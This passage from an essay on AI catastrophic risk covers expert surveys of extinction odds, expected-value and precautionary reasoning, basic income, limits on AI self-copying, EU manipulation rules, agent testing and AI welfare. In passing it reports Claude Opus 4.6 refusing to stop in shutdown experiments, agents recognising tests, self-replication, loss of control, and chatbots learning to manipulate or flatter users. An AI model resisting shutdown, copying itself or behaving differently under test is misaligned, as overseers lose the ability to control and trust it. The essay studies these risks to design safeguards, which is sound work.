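Other objections would lower the figure. Thorstad's criticism of instrumental convergence weakens the case for premises 4 and 5, and Uuk and colleagues' review rated the evidence for loss of control only "weakly plausible". Grace argues that AI values needn't match ours exactly. People's values differ too, and an AI system whose values fell within the human range might be no worse to live under than another person. Even people with bad values mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest, and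 the same might be true of some AI systems. It is still unknown how close an AI system's values would need to be to ours.

According to the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises without looking at the original ones, and got 3%, later about 4%. Shah called the difference from Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. All these figures seem best read that way. They are precise enough to distinguish a risk of a few per cent from one in a million, but not 4% from 8%.

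### What experts say when asked

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The survey had three rounds, and between rounds the experts could read one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a separate survey, from May and June 2026, of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that survey used four differently worded questions about extinction or a similar outcome. The table also includes 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk who attended a 2026 summit on the subject.

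| Who answered | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 experts, 2025 | Misaligned AI kills over a million people, costs over $100 billion, or does comparable harm | 2030 | 17%, or 9% with precautions |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or something similar | Varied | 5%, or 10% on one wording |
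| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

The numbers look inconsistent mainly because they are for different outcomes. A loss of $100 billion is less than the $160 billion that Carlsmith gives for Hurricane Katrina, so a single very expensive software failure could count as a "catastrophe" for the 272 experts. The 2026 survey also asked about smaller disasters, and the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the median was at most 5% by the same date.

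The answers differed about fivefold depending on the assumed speed of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. AI systems already do much of the work of designing their successors, so the slow scenario looks dated, but robots are still far from matching people at most physical jobs.

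The wording of the question also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction encourages people to take it seriously. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that avoided this by asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5%, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century may still worry more about fraud this year.

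Many experts haven't encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. People who know the arguments well aren't neutral either, since many of them entered the field because they were worried. This is a reason for caution about the summit attendees' 25%, and Carlsmith acknowledges the same problem with his friends and colleagues.

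Prominent individuals often give higher numbers than the large surveys. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity after superintelligence arrives at 10% to 20% (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate above 10% within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. These are informed opinions, but neither comes from a calculation that others could check.

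None of these figures isolates competition for resources. The two closest risks that Saeri and colleagues covered are the concentration of power in a few hands and inequality with unemployment. Their experts gave each an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical fixes alone can't easily change this.

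### Acting on an uncertain risk

The usual approach is to compare expected values. A precaution is worth buying if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Saeri and colleagues' experts thought that "pragmatic" and affordable precautions would lower the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment by eight percentage points over five years. If the catastrophe were a loss of exactly $100 billion, that reduction would be worth

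$$0.08 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$8\text{ billion}.$$

If the catastrophe killed a million people, and we value each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use, the reduction would be worth $800 billion. Both outcomes just meet the panel's definition of a catastrophe, so the value of the reduction varies a hundredfold depending on which one the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also left "pragmatic" undefined, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

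The method works less well as the stakes rise. If a life is valued at $10 million, human extinction would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, even ignoring future generations. Reducing its probability by one in ten thousand would then be worth $8 trillion. Nobody can measure such a small change, so supporters of almost any project could claim that it produces one.

Müller and colleagues rely instead on the precautionary principle. They cite the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They go further than the Declaration: because some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse, they consider preparing for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion to be the only acceptable course.

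A standard objection is that planning for the worst can justify anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, because each could have a terrible result. Banning advanced AI could mean doing without a cure for a future pandemic, or leaving AI development to a less careful government. Carlsmith mentions nuclear power as a real example. After several accidents, countries like the United States built much less of it, which plausibly did more harm than good.

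The Rio wording mostly avoids this objection because it applies only to cost-effective measures. But deciding which measures are cost-effective still requires estimating the uncertain probabilities. The wording remains useful on the burden of proof, because it means a government shouldn't wait for certainty before acting to prevent a harm it couldn't undo.

People who disagree about the odds can still agree on some measures. Suppose a precaution removes a tenth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should buy it if the harm would be more than 50 times the cost. At 5%, the harm would have to be more than 200 times the cost, and at 0.1%, more than 10,000 times. But if the precaution also prevents enough ordinary fraud to pay for itself, all three people should want it. Saeri and colleagues make a similar case for acting on AI models directly, because the same model can help with cyberattacks,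 disinformation and weapons, and one safeguard on it could reduce several risks.

A safety measure that is worth its cost to the world may not be worth it to the company that pays for it. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged users and the public the most vulnerable, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility. A developer that slows down to make its systems safer loses business to competitors, while everybody shares the benefit. Neil Thompson, who worked on the study, says in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat risks this high as intolerable. Those industries also have regulators who make every competitor pay for safety.

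### An income that keeps its value

An assured income would help if machines could outbid people, whether or not any AI system had goals of its own, and it would also help if AI only caused ordinary unemployment. Today, paying $1,500 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $4.9 trillion a year, or around 15% of US output, before subtracting taxes recovered and existing benefits replaced. If AI made the economy ten times larger, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, the same income would take about 1.5% of output.

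That suggests passing the law early but letting the payments grow only as wages fall. Waiting would be cheaper in the short run, but people may have less political influence later.

The payments would also have to keep up with the prices of what people need. Korinek expects the things machines need to become cheaper faster than the things people need, because the things people need take more human labour to produce. An official measure of inflation that included chips and computing could therefore show falling prices while food and heating became more expensive. Tying the payments to the cost of food, housing and energy would avoid this. Korinek also notes that technology could reduce what a person needs to live on, which would make the promise easier to keep.

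Reserving some property for people protects them even if a future government stops the payments. It would also limit the damage if AI systems gained the right to own things. But the owners can't sell the property when they need money for an operation or want to move. A public fund that owned land and energy and paid everyone a dividend would reduce that problem, though people would then depend on whoever ran the fund.

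Neither measure would stop an agent that takes resources by force or fraud.

### Limits on copying

Rana and Singh propose checking AI deployments for five properties that together would let them evolve:

- The system can make new copies or instances of itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code pass from one version to the next.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, merging or further training.
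- Rewards, user engagement or market success favour some versions over others.
- The system can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

Many ordinary products have most of these properties. A customer-service agent that remembers past cases, rewrites its own instructions, is judged on customer ratings and uses a browser has four of the five. Strict rules for every such product would be expensive and prevent little harm. The property this agent lacks, the ability to copy itself, would turn it into a growing population, so it makes sense to put the strictest limits on self-copying.

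Rana and Singh would forbid AI systems to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record which earlier systems each one came from, sign every variant so that it can be revoked, and run shutdown tests planned in advance. Most software firms already track versions of their code, so the records should be fairly cheap. The ban on buying cloud capacity would cost more, because a company may want its agent to rent extra servers on a busy day. Requiring a person to approve purchases above a limit would keep most of the ban's benefit.

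The shutdown tests could catch refusals to stop like those of Claude Opus 4.6 in the SysAdmin experiments.

Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but mainly list yes-or-no rules. They don't specify how much variation, or how many generations, would make a system dangerous. The rules also won't stop people who ignore them, such as a criminal who downloads a model and keeps no ancestry records. Still, both sides of the dispute about evolution favour limits on self-copying.

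### Rules on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

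The law covers techniques that have this effect whether or not that is their aim, which matters for chatbots that learn to manipulate because training rewards it. A chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in the few users who welcomed it could well fall under the ban. But the ban requires significant harm, which excludes a great deal. A companion app that hints at a secret to make someone stay another minute and a half probably harms each person too little to be covered, even if it does this to millions. The ban would also be hard to apply to a model that overwhelms people with mostly accurate facts.

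A stricter law would cover more manipulation, but it could also prohibit a charity's appeal or a doctor's warning. The present wording seems a reasonable compromise for a ban. Less burdensome rules might be enough for smaller harms. For example, companion apps could be required to let users leave without pressing them to stay.

The EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models before release for four risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to report what they find to the EU's AI Office. This takes staff time and may delay releases. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's obligations also apply to companies that don't sign. The Act also lets the European Commission restrict or recall a dangerous model. This power took effect in August 2026, and some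 forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought it could lead to the first case of a major government blocking a release.

### Testing agents and slowing down

Outside testing is useful under nearly every view of what goals AI agents would have. Testers who don't work for the developer have less reason to overlook a bad result, and the same tests can find an agent that oversteps its task, misleads users or tries to copy itself. A few weeks of testing costs little compared with training a leading model. But the developer has to let outsiders see confidential systems, which creates a security risk.

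The main weakness of testing is that agents can recognise tests and rare faults can escape them, so a pass may mean little. Testing is worth more if it continues after release, when there are far more runs to check. It also has to be able to delay a release, which expert testing did not do for the GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering.

Slowing the development of AI would give testers more time. The best evidence that experts think speed matters is the 2026 survey, in which their median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Both optimists and pessimists explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the eight-point difference doesn't measure how much a slowdown would reduce the risk, because a world where AI progress is naturally slow differs in other ways from one where governments hold it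 back.

A delay also postpones the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of these deaths, each year of delay would cost 600,000 lives. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cost about 800 million, so the delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than

$$\frac{600{,}000}{800{,}000{,}000} = 0.075\%.$$

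If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points to be justified. Anyone who accepts the surveys' figures should find it easy to believe that a delay would meet the lower threshold, and at least plausible that it would meet this higher one, if people use the extra year to make AI safer. A superforecaster who puts the total risk at 1% should doubt that one year could remove three-quarters of it.

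A slowdown by one company would achieve much less, because its competitors would carry on. Governments can act quickly. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But that involved one government and one company. An agreement among rival countries would take longer and would need a way to check compliance.

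### If AI systems' needs carry moral weight

All these calculations count only harm to people. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but left the answers out of their main figures because the scale for rating harm didn't cover harm to AI systems. If some AI systems can suffer or enjoy their existence, their need for electricity could matter morally, not only as a business cost.

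In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) consider two mistakes people might make about AI consciousness. They might treat conscious systems as objects and cause suffering on an enormous scale. Or they might treat unconscious systems as conscious, and give them resources and rights at the expense of people and animals who can suffer. Fernandez and colleagues consider the first mistake worse. They think present systems are probably not conscious, but that nobody has a reliable test for consciousness.

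The precautionary principle is little help here because it supports both restricting AI systems and protecting them. Someone who fears AI takeover would restrict what the systems can own and how they can copy themselves, while someone who fears for the systems' welfare might protect them in case they need it. Even safety testing could be cruel, since it puts agents through staged threats of deletion.

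In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that some digital minds might get far more well-being out of a unit of resources than people do, for example because they run faster or feel more intensely. If the only aim were to produce as much well-being as possible, such minds should get everything. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that giving them 99.99% of resources and people 0.01% would be nearly as good by that standard, and could still leave people very rich if digital minds made the economy large enough.

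In Korinek's model, supporting the original human population takes about 2% of the land if each machine does the work of 100 people. For 0.01% to be enough, each machine would have to do the work of about 20,000 people. Agreeing early on to a 0.01% share for people would therefore be disastrous for them, even if the same share might be generous much later.

If every conscious AI system had a right to a basic supply of compute, copying could multiply the claims quickly. If one system and each of its copies made a new copy every day, there would be more than a million claims after 20 days. Human families can't grow that fast, so a welfare state can promise support to every child. A similar promise to AI systems would require a limit on how many of them anyone may create.

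Carlsmith doesn't claim that people have a deep right to power over AI systems, and he thinks that sharing power with some of them may be right. But people should choose this knowingly rather than have it forced on them by systems they can no longer control. Fernandez and colleagues recommend that developers not deliberately build conscious AI for now. This would require a much smaller sacrifice than deciding, once such systems existed in large numbers, whether they or people should go without power.
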